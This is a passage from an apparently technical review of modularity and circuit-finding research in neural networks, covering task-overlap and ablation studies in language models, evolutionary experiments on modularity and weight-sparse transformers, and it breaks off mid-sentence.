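Runs with different seeds produce only moderately similar subcomponents. On average, a subcomponent from one run has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with its closest match in another, compared with 0.01 before training. Grouping the subcomponents raises this only to 0.32. Comparing only the directions that subcomponents read from or write to gives a similarity of about 0.5, whereas per-layer transcoders trained on activations reach 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that there may be many equally good decompositions. That could be right, but then a list of modules from one run would be quite different from a list from another.

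The method also requires a lot of computation. The network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model under study. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training this network took roughly twice as much computation as training the language model, not counting the repeated runs with ablated weights. Llama 3.1 8B, in which Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons, is more than a hundred times larger than the language model under study.

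### A criterion for classifiers

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) approach decomposition from a software engineering perspective. They ask whether a classifier can be split into smaller networks, one per class, that together make the same decisions. Component $k$ is a copy of the network that keeps only a set $S_k$ of its units and gives a score for class $k$. The combined prediction is the class with the highest score.

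Ordinary test inputs would make this too easy, because most of them are far from the boundary between classes. Lee and colleagues therefore use the 20 percent of inputs on which the original network's two highest scores are closest. If $\hat y$ is the original prediction, $\hat y'$ the combined one and $S$ the full set of units, the network passes if

$$\Pr[\hat y'\neq\hat y]\le0.1,\qquad \frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}\le0.5,\qquad \frac{|S_k|}{|S|}\le0.7$$

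for every class $k$ and every pair of classes $i$ and $j$. The weights stay frozen, and training only decides which half of the units each component keeps.

The language transformer BERT-small passed on DBPedia-14, a text classification task with 14 classes. Its components disagreed with the original model on 5.2 percent of the difficult inputs, and the largest overlap between two components was 0.36. BERT-small failed on AG News, which has four classes, because its components disagreed with the original 21 percent of the time. Two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Masks that preserved the classifiers' decisions were nearly identical for all classes, and masks that differed between classes changed too many decisions. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers are largely decomposable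 and vision models are not, but one pass in two text tasks and failures on a single image dataset are weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

The pass is less impressive than it looks, because random masks would also meet the limit of 0.5. Two random halves of a network have an expected Jaccard overlap of one third, and 14 halves can't have an average overlap below 0.30 however we choose them. An overlap of 0.36 is therefore close to chance. Lee and colleagues compare their masks with those of other pruning methods, but don't list random masks among their baselines.

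On DBPedia-14, one of those pruning methods, Wanda, removed half of the weights from every component and changed only 1 percent of the difficult decisions, but the components had an overlap of 0.99. A single shared half of BERT-small's weights can therefore handle all 14 classes, and more accurately than the separate components do. The criterion requires only that some separate components exist, so a network with enough redundancy could pass even if it normally uses the same weights for everything. Each component also runs as a separate copy, so the test doesn't measure how strongly the units for one class affect those for another in the original network.

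## Comparing tasks by overlap and ablation

Finding a small circuit for one task doesn't show whether other tasks use the same parts. To find out, researchers pick the most important units for each of several tasks and count how many they share. They then ablate one task's units and measure how much performance drops on the others. In a network with functional modules, related tasks should share many more units than unrelated tasks do. Ablating one task's units should also mostly harm that task and related ones, which is the last of the five predictions from Simon's theory.

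### Chance overlap

Suppose a network has $N$ units and we pick a fraction $f$ of them for each of two tasks. Two random sets of $fN$ units share $f^2N$ units on average, so their Jaccard overlap is about

$$\frac{f^2N}{2fN-f^2N}=\frac{f}{2-f}.$$

The overlap expected by chance, measured as intersection over union, is 0.05 percent for the top 0.1 percent of units and 5.3 percent for the top 10 percent. An observed overlap of 5 percent would therefore be a hundred times the chance level in the first case and slightly below it in the second.

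Even an overlap far above chance can be hard to interpret. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), Philipp Mondorf and colleagues found that similar operations on strings of symbols have overlapping circuits, and they combined these circuits to represent more complex operations. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that 78 percent of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) are also used in a task about coloured objects. Both groups took the overlap as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. But as Michael Li and Nishant Subramani point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two tasks may also share a part because every task needs it. To tell these explanations apart, we have to compare unrelated tasks too.

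### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks from four domains that different networks in the human brain are thought to handle. Eight tasks test language, such as subject-verb agreement. Twenty test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Neuroscientists haven't measured brain responses to many of these tasks, so the division into domains is partly a hypothesis.

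The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, Han and colleagues used pairs of prompts where the model answers both correctly. They applied attribution patching to the MLP neurons at the last token before the answer, summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs, and kept the top 0.1 percent. This gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

Tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9 percent, and tasks from different domains 3.0 percent. According to the supplement, these are plain Jaccard overlaps, unlike the rescaled values in one of the paper's diagrams, so we can compare them directly with the chance level of 0.05 percent. The domains are clearly distinct but far from separate, since even tasks from different domains overlap at sixty times the chance level. In a model with 2,000 neurons per task, two tasks from the same domain would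 share about 460 neurons, two tasks from different domains about 117, and two random sets about 2.

Some of this sharing could arise because the selected neurons are concentrated in the same middle and late layers. However, random sets would reach 3.0 percent only if they all came from the same 1.7 percent of the network, about one layer of a 64-layer model. So some neurons must matter both for arithmetic and for judging emotions. Some of them may simply have a large effect on whatever word comes next.

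The contrast between domains also depends on how many neurons we select:

| Neurons selected per task | Chance overlap | Overlap across domains | Overlap within domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

With the top 5 percent of neurons, tasks from the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as tasks from different domains. Han and colleagues say this is because the most specialised neurons score highest, and larger sets add weaker neurons that many tasks share. If that is right, each domain has a small group of specialised neurons and also relies on many neurons that it shares with other domains.

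They also clustered the tasks by overlap and compared the clusters with the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones, was 0.78, a close match. Because they had set the number of clusters to four, the result supports where they drew the boundaries between domains more than it supports dividing the tasks into four.

### Damage within and across domains

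For the ablation test, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another. They replaced the activations of those neurons with the values from the alternative version of the second task's prompt. When the two tasks came from the same domain, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average. When they came from different domains, it fell by 2.5 points. The domains varied a lot:

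| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average within-domain drop of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of different tasks within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference between damage inside and outside the domain was not statistically significant.

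Some tasks within a domain are also very similar. For example, the arithmetic tasks include adding two numbers written as digits and adding two written as words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Neurons that handle this template could raise the overlap among physical tasks without doing any physical reasoning. One could check this by putting physical and social questions into identical templates and seeing which tasks still share neurons.

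Han and colleagues also give an example of how ablation affects ordinary writing. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5 percent of language neurons to zero, the answer had the physics right but contained grammatical errors. When they did the same to the physical reasoning neurons, the grammar was fine but the physics was wrong. The example illustrates a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists look for in patients with brain damage, but it covers only one question.

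### The GPT-2 and semantic controls

The prompts might create the appearance of modules, since physical questions mention objects and social questions mention people. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which does well on the language tasks but gives nearly the same answer to both versions of most reasoning questions. In GPT-2, the overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. They conclude that the modular structure depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks.

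GPT-2 isn't an ideal control, though. It is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six models, and attribution scores are bound to be noisy when a model's answer barely changes between the two prompts. A closer comparison would use the same large model on questions it gets wrong. The supplement also overstates the contrast by calling the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model. On the standardised measure it reports, GPT-2 scores 0.37 and every large model scores at least 0.68.

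A second control tests whether similar wording or meaning could explain the clusters. The researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of by shared neurons. The adjusted Rand index was 0.39 with sentence embeddings (vectors meant to capture the meaning of a sentence), 0.36 with averaged word vectors, 0.12 with word counts, and 0.04 with Qwen's own input vectors, all well below the 0.78 with shared neurons. In a regression that controlled for prompt similarity, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons, although the effect was much smaller with sentence embeddings (0.14) than with the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47).

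So the meaning of the prompts explains part of the pattern but not all of it. But these controls don't account for similarities between the answers. Neurons at the last token can readily affect which word the model predicts next, and two tasks with numbers as answers might share neurons that make numbers more likely, whatever the calculation was. Comparing tasks from different domains with the same possible answers would help to show whether the overlap comes from similar calculations or similar answers.

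### Recurring parts and specific parts

Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) ask whether the same parts of a circuit matter on every prompt for a task, and whether that task depends on those parts more than other tasks do. They studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard versions of the ARC science exam.

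They scored every unit on each of 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10 percent as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. A task's circuit $S$ consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

To measure specificity, they set the activations in a circuit to zero. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after they ablate the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

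$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A gap of zero means that a task suffers no more from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. Li and Subramani did all this with two scoring methods, integrated gradients and RelP, and for two sizes of unit:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
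| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Large components recur from prompt to prompt but aren't specific to a task, while neurons are task-specific but rarely recur. Ablating with average activations instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

In a typical prompt's circuit, only about 4 percent of the neurons recur on at least half of the prompts for the same task. This reuse is low but still above chance, because if the circuits were random, each neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits and almost none would appear in 500.

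The result for large components follows partly from their size. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so the top 10 percent is about 24 components. The model has 26 MLP blocks, and integrated gradients almost always ranks these above the heads, so the circuit for any task is roughly the set of MLP blocks. Boolean logic and IOI have identical circuits in the Gemma models. Each of these blocks contains 9,216 neurons, so a task probably needs most of the blocks. In the Llama and Qwen models, the circuits contain more heads, and two tasks share a little under half of their combined components, far above the chance level of about 5 percent.

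Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six tasks share in Llama 3.2 3B, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Another attends to the tokens that matter for the task at hand, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in an IOI sentence. This second head's function is useful and quite general, so its use in unrelated tasks is little evidence that they share an algorithm.

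The components that two tasks don't share might still be specific to one task. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating only the components that are in one task's circuit but not the other's. In most cases, this hurt performance on other tasks at least as much as on the task whose components were removed. Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy on addition by 95 percent and on the other tasks by 25 percent on average.

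In Gemma 2 2B, SAE latents behaved much more like neurons than like large components, which recur more across tasks. Average reuse was 17.3 percent for latents and 9.4 percent for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was about the same, at 28.3 percent of the original accuracy for latents and 29.7 percent for neurons. Latent circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons.

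Training may make circuits less consistent over time. Li and Subramani followed the language model OLMo 2 1B through its training, using a stricter definition of reuse in which a component must appear in 95 percent of the prompts' circuits. Reuse ranged from 44 to 67 percent across tasks early in training and had mostly fallen below 26 percent by the later stages. The model may have gradually learned to handle different prompts in different ways, but the trend is hard to interpret because its accuracy on several tasks was close to chance for most of training.

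### Two scoring methods, two circuits

The two scoring methods often select different parts of a model for the same task's circuit. For the same task and model, the circuits that Li and Subramani found with integrated gradients and with RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 for neurons. With integrated gradients alone, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method changed these circuits more than the choice of task did.

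Much of the disagreement is about the type of component. In Gemma 2 2B, the IOI circuit is 95 percent MLP blocks according to integrated gradients and 81 percent attention heads according to RelP. Two researchers who each used only one of these methods could easily reach very different accounts of how the model does the task.

Errors in the scoring method affect overlap measurements more than ablation results. If a method wrongly includes irrelevant neurons in a task's set, ablating the set should usually do less selective damage, so such errors are unlikely to produce a large specificity gap. But if a method gives certain neurons high scores whatever the task, perhaps because their activations are large, all tasks will seem to overlap. Han and colleagues used ordinary attribution patching and don't compare it with another scoring method, so the overlap they found across domains could be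 partly a product of the method. The difference between within-domain and cross-domain damage is harder to explain this way.

### How far the two studies conflict

Han and colleagues report that models are modular, and Li and Subramani report that circuits aren't specific to tasks. These findings are compatible because Han and colleagues studied only neurons, while the lack of specificity applies to heads and MLP blocks. For neurons, both studies find that damage is selective.

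Neither study finds that unrelated tasks use separate neurons. The overlap between most neuron circuits in Li and Subramani is above chance, though they describe it as near zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit has 916 neurons and shares an average of 51 with another task's circuit. Random sets of neurons of the same sizes as the circuits would share about 9.

The studies also measure different kinds of specificity. Li and Subramani compare a task's own circuit with the circuits of other tasks. Han and colleagues ablate only other tasks' neurons, and test whether a task's performance drops more when those neurons belong to a related task than to an unrelated one. If every task had its own separate neurons and there were no larger domains, Li and Subramani would find a large gap and Han and colleagues would find no difference. The large gap that Li and Subramani found therefore neither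 supports nor undermines the domains that Han and colleagues report. The only closely related tasks that Li and Subramani used are the two versions of ARC, which share many neurons, with an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56.

The thresholds differ less than they seem to. Ten percent of neurons per prompt is a hundred times 0.1 percent per task, but few neurons recur on half of the prompts, as the method also requires, so the average task circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains only 0.9 percent of the neurons. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 1 percent in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 29.0 points within domains and about 6 points across them. In Gemma, four of the six tasks lost between 26 and 31 percent of their accuracy when another task's circuit was ablated. The smaller model may have less capacity to keep tasks separate, or setting neurons to zero may do more general damage in it. Nobody has run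 both tests on the same model with the same tasks.

The neurons a study finds can also depend on how its prompt pairs differ, so two studies could use the same exam and find different neurons. For the ARC questions, Li and Subramani made the alternative prompt by reordering the answers so that a different letter became correct. Both versions require the same scientific fact, so the scores favour neurons that help to pick the right letter over neurons that encode the science. Han and colleagues mostly changed the content of the question, such as whether someone won or lost a competition.

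The most important difference between the studies is how they combine scores across prompts. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for the right answer on 5 percent of prompts and nothing on the others, while a second neuron adds 0.4 on every prompt. Their average contributions are 0.5 and 0.4. Han and colleagues add up scores over prompts, so they would rank the first neuron higher. Li and Subramani would leave it out, because it matters on far fewer than half of the prompts. The sets of neurons that Han and colleagues found could therefore consist of neurons that each matter on only a few prompts and rarely work together. Such sets would be specific to a domain but would not be modules in the sense of groups that work as a unit. Han and colleagues could check this by calculating reuse from the scores they already have.

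In a related 2026 study, Michael Hanna and colleagues compared formal language tasks, such as those on word forms and syntax, with functional ones that require reasoning or knowledge. According to Han and colleagues, the study found some separation between the two kinds of circuit. Han and colleagues object that the functional category combines several abilities that are separate in the brain. Their own results suggest the objection matters, since the overlap across domains was much lower for language than for any of the three kinds of reasoning.

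### Modules found from activations

These studies all start with tasks that researchers chose and labelled, so they can only find modules that match the labels. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find modules without choosing their functions in advance. They ran three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on a collection of texts and recorded how active each neuron was on each text, scaled to make neurons comparable. They then tried to divide the neurons and the texts into $K$ groups each, so that each group of neurons was especially active on its own group of texts.

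If $A_{ij}$ is the scaled activity of neuron $i$ on text $j$, and module $k$ consists of the neurons $U_k$ and the texts $S_k$, they maximise the product of

$$\xi=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)}.$$

The first quantity is the average activity inside the modules. Maximising it alone could produce one huge module and several tiny ones, so the product also includes $B$, which is larger when the modules are similar in size. The algorithm moves each neuron in turn to the module that increases the product most, then does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes module.

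For the largest model and ten modules, the average activity inside modules was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for ordinary k-means clustering and 0.52 for a standard method that also groups neurons and texts together. In a heatmap of the ten neuron groups against the ten text groups, activity is high along the diagonal and low elsewhere. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the modules are functionally separate.

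The heatmap is weak evidence for that claim because the algorithm searches for exactly this pattern. It also assigns each neuron to only one module, so the modules can't overlap. Yu and colleagues describe this restriction as a simplification that picks out each neuron's main function, and suggest using activations afterwards to find its other functions. That is a sensible way to start, but it means we can't use the method to test whether neurons are shared.

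The method also can't determine how many modules there are. If all $K$ modules have equal numbers of neurons and texts, $B$ is proportional to $1/K^2$, so doubling the number of modules divides $B$ by four. In the 7-billion-parameter model, going from five modules to ten divided $B$ by 4.04. The average activity inside modules rose only from 0.45 to 0.70, far too little to offset that drop. The product will therefore tend to be highest for a small number of modules, even in a network that has many.

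Groups of neurons that are active on the same texts could arise without training, like the groups Fernando and Guitchounts found in the untrained OLMo model. We therefore need an untrained copy of the model as the baseline, rather than other clustering methods applied to the trained model.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate how much a part matters, because other parts may compensate when it is removed. Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that do little on ordinary IOI prompts but start to supply the right name when researchers remove the heads that normally do so. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a similar effect between whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect.

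Suppose one part writes $a=1.2$ towards the right answer and a backup writes $b=\max(0,\,1-a)$. Normally the backup writes 0 and the total is 1.2. If we ablate the first part, the backup writes 1, so the total falls only to 1. Ablating only the backup changes nothing, and ablating both reduces the total to 0. Attribution patching scores the first part at 1.2, because the backup doesn't respond to very small changes in $a$, and scores the backup at 0. The first part therefore counts fully towards overlap with other tasks, even though ablating it hardly changes the answer, and the backup appears in no task's set.

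Self-repair can also make a shared part look specialised. If two tasks depend equally on the same part, but only one has a backup for it, ablating the part will damage only the task without the backup.

IOI was an odd case in Li and Subramani's experiments because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Their work with SAE latents suggests a simpler explanation than self-repair. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 latents that recur across IOI prompts also did no harm, but removing the top 10 percent of latents for each individual prompt made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely (12 to 20 units on the natural logarithm scale). They conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, and that the latents that determine the name vary by prompt.

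### Shared machinery

In the worked example of a circuit, node E got a low score because it was almost equally active on both prompts, even though the model needed it. For the same reason, neither the scores nor the main ablation test of Han and colleagues can detect components that the model needs equally for both versions of a question.

This helps explain why damaging the language neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by less than half a point. Han and colleagues suggest that language processing in early layers turns the question into a form that the reasoning neurons can work on. If they are right, the damage should also hurt reasoning. But the two versions of a physics question are usually equally grammatical, so neurons that track agreement probably have similar activations on both, and swapping those activations does little.

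Setting the neurons to zero is a better test here, and the supplement reports it for Qwen2.5-32B. The loss in other domains was still only 0.7 points. The language neurons that Han and colleagues selected therefore don't seem essential for understanding a question, or else the model can easily replace them. They may mostly determine the form of the next word, which is what most of the language tasks test.

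In the same supplementary experiment, the size of the damage depended heavily on the replacement values. For formal reasoning, within-domain accuracy fell by 32.9 points when the researchers used values from the alternative prompt, by 8.0 with average values and by 6.2 with zeros. The alternative values do more damage because they push the model towards the wrong answer. Suppose the selected neurons contribute 0.8 to the lead of the right answer and the rest of the network contributes 0.2. With the selected neurons at zero, the right answer still leads by 0.2. If their contribution changes to $-0.8$, the wrong answer leads by 0.6. The large drops show that the selected neurons carry a lot of the information that distinguishes the two prompts, but not that the model can't answer correctly without them.

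Zero ablation has the opposite problem, because it also destroys activity that every task needs. This is one reason Li and Subramani find so little specificity for whole MLP blocks. Using both kinds of ablation is more informative than using either alone. Damage that is selective under both, as it was for language in Qwen2.5-32B, is more convincing than damage that is selective only under a test that leaves out what the two prompts have in common.

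### Skills without their own neurons

A skill may also have no dedicated set of neurons. In *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025), Eric Michaud and colleagues tried to turn general models into narrow ones by pruning the parts a chosen skill doesn't need. They found that skills often don't correspond neatly to any set of prunable parts, so removing everything else damages the skill, and keeping the skill intact preserves other abilities too. Pruning could still work better than training a small model to imitate the large one, so the skills were partly localised.

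A network with two neurons can illustrate the problem. Suppose one skill depends on a quantity $a$, another depends on $b$, and the neurons hold

$$h_1=a+b,\qquad h_2=a-b.$$

Later layers can recover $a$ as $(h_1+h_2)/2$ and $b$ as $(h_1-h_2)/2$. Both skills depend on both neurons, so their overlap is 100 percent, and removing either neuron damages both skills. But removing the direction $(1,1)$ eliminates $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, because the skills are completely separate in another basis.

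High neuron overlap between tasks, or damage to other tasks after ablation, is therefore not enough to reject modularity. SAE latents are an alternative to neurons as the parts to compare, but in Gemma 2 2B they were no more specific to tasks than neurons.

### Selective damage and weak coupling

Now take the most favourable outcome, in which ablating the neurons for one task leaves another task's accuracy exactly as it was. The two groups of neurons could still be strongly coupled. Suppose a unit for task $B$ has the activation

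$$v=t+0.8\,u,$$

where $u$ is the activation of a unit for task $A$, and $t$ is 3 when the right answer to task $B$ is yes and $-3$ when it is no. The model says yes when $v$ is positive. Changing $u$ from 1 to $-1$ changes $v$ by 1.6, a large effect, but $v$ keeps its sign and the answer to task $B$ stays right. Accuracy counts only whether the right answer wins, so the coupling is invisible. On rare inputs where $t$ is close to zero, the same coupling would decide the answer.

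Cross-task damage also doesn't show that two groups of neurons are coupled, because it measures only what each task depends on. Two groups that don't affect one another may both depend on the same early layer, and damaging that layer will then hurt both tasks. Even when ablating one group harms the other group's task, that task may use both groups separately.

To measure coupling, we would have to change the activations of one task's neurons and record how much the other task's neurons change in response. The other neurons must be in later layers, since a neuron can't affect earlier layers on the same token. The comparison should include random groups of neurons from the same layers, and the full range of inputs rather than only the prompts for the two tasks. Han and colleagues mention that researchers could study the flow of information between domains much more easily in language models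 than in brains. Their ablation experiments already make the necessary changes, so they would only need to record the other neurons' activations as well as the final answer.

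## Experiments that change the training or the architecture

All the tests so far are done on networks that have already been trained, so they may find structure but can't show what caused it. To find the cause, researchers train networks on the same task and change one thing, such as a penalty on connections. They can also build in modules or sparsity from the start and check whether the expected benefits follow, such as smaller circuits or parts with different functions.

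### Goals that change

The oldest of these experiments use simulated evolution. A program starts with random networks, copies the ones that do best on a task, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats this for thousands of generations. This usually produces a network without modules. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even networks that start out modular soon lose their modules, because so many possible changes connect one module to another that one of them almost always improves performance. If a thousand parts form ten equal modules, for example, about 90 percent of the possible connections between parts join different modules.

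*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes circuits of NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. They had to compute

$$(x\;\text{EQ}\;y)\;\text{AND}\;(w\;\text{EQ}\;z),$$

where EQ is true if its two inputs are equal. The two halves of this task have nothing to do with each other until the last step. The obvious modular design needs 12 gates, five for each EQ and two for the AND. Evolution found a non-modular circuit with 11, and no smaller circuit can do the job. So economy doesn't always favour modules.

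Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve when the goal keeps changing but its subproblems stay the same. For example, the goal might alternate between "either $x$ and $y$ differ or $w$ and $z$ differ" and "both pairs differ". A circuit with a separate part for each pair only has to change its last step at each switch, while a circuit that mixes the pairs may have to change throughout. *Facilitated Variation* compares NAND circuits that evolved under changing goals of this kind with others that evolved under a fixed goal. The fixed-goal circuits were not modular, even though their goal could be divided into separate subproblems.

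However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that changing goals increases modularity only at certain rates of change and can fail to do so in other types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports one such failure in a model of gene regulation in hosts and parasites. The model's targets alternated, but modularity did not increase at any setting, nor did it increase when only half of the genes had to keep up with the changing target.

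It's hard to say whether language models train under changing goals. Different texts share subproblems, since a physics question and a news article both need grammar. But each training step averages over many kinds of text, so the goal hardly changes between steps. Ordinary training may therefore be closer to training under a fixed goal, where modules didn't evolve.

### A cost for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, they evolved networks to recognise patterns and solve logic problems. They selected one group for performance alone and the other for both performance and a low connection cost. The connection cost counted in only 25 percent of selection decisions, because they assumed that natural selection acts more strongly on performance.

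Their main measure of cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the nodes placed to minimise this sum. One connection of length 4 adds as much to the sum as sixteen of length 1, which favours groups of close neighbours. Counting the connections instead gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on distance.

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost makes networks hierarchical as well as modular, with modules nested inside larger ones. Networks with the cost also performed better and adapted faster to new environments than networks without it, which did not become hierarchical even when the task was. Hierarchy helped networks adapt even after the researchers controlled for modularity. These results partly support Simon's watchmaker argument, which also links hierarchy to faster evolution, although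 the hierarchy in these simulations arose from the connection cost and not because unfinished networks fell apart.

The closest counterpart in gradient descent is a penalty on the size of the weights, and the evidence that it produces modularity is mixed. When Filan and colleagues trained image classifiers with an $L_1$ penalty and pruned them, none was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. But the work on Poisson noise-motivated regularisation mentioned earlier reports that a different kind of penalty does produce modular connectivity. The tasks may matter as much as the penalty, since classifying single digits doesn't obviously divide into halves.

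### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, a much stronger constraint than a penalty. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They still computed a gradient for every weight, so a zeroed weight could return if an update made it larger than one of the weights that would otherwise be kept. The models also had some activation sparsity, with at most a quarter of the activations nonzero.

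To see whether this makes circuits smaller, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they trained a mask that freezes as many nodes as possible at their average activation while the remaining circuit reaches a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer). A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a coordinate of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

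At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

However, the main measure of size is the number of edges, and sparse weights lower this number by definition. In a dense model, nearly every possible connection between nodes exists. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense circuit has 100 edges and a sparse one might have 15, although both involve the same 20 nodes. We therefore can't tell from the factor of 16 how much of the improvement comes from tasks needing fewer nodes. Comparing node counts would separate the two effects.

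#### Closing a quotation

The clearest example is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer become active: one is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to select the position it attends to and copies the value of the second neuron.

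Suppose the string is ten tokens long, the head gives the opening mark a score of 4 and every other token a score of 0, and the second neuron has a value of $+1$ or $-1$ at the mark and 0 elsewhere (the numbers are illustrative). Attention turns the scores into weights with the exponential function, so the head's output is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+9}\times(\pm1)\approx\pm0.86,$$

and its sign says which mark to use.

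Another circuit decides whether a list of numbers is nested inside a second list, and so needs two closing brackets instead of one. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. If the circuit works this way, the model should mistake some long nested lists for flat ones, because two open brackets in forty tokens give an average of only 0.05, while one in ten gives 0.1. Gao and colleagues found that it does. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

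A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a high faithfulness score. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because the circuits looked simple, and they spent about a day on each.

These circuits are sparse, but they are not modules. The four main components of the quotation circuit (two neurons and two attention channels) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 edges. Most of these components' connections therefore serve other purposes. Some nodes respond to the same thing throughout the training text, but others don't, and concepts in the more complex tasks are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could check whether the circuits for the 20 tasks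 overlap more than expected by chance.

#### The cost

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of this is due to hardware. An H100 graphics card can perform about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits that could skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

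Even without this obstacle, allowing fewer weights to be nonzero, with the total number of weights fixed, makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, though Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Since a circuit can be larger because the model has learned more, comparisons of circuit size need to use models with the same loss, as Gao and colleagues did.

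#### Bridges to dense models

Most people who want to understand a model have an existing dense one in mind, so Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one. "Bridges" translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translations. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those made by running the first layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other.

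A change to one channel of the sparse model can then be carried over to the dense model. If the channel has the value $a$ on the actual prompt and $a'$ on the alternative, the change to the dense model's activations is

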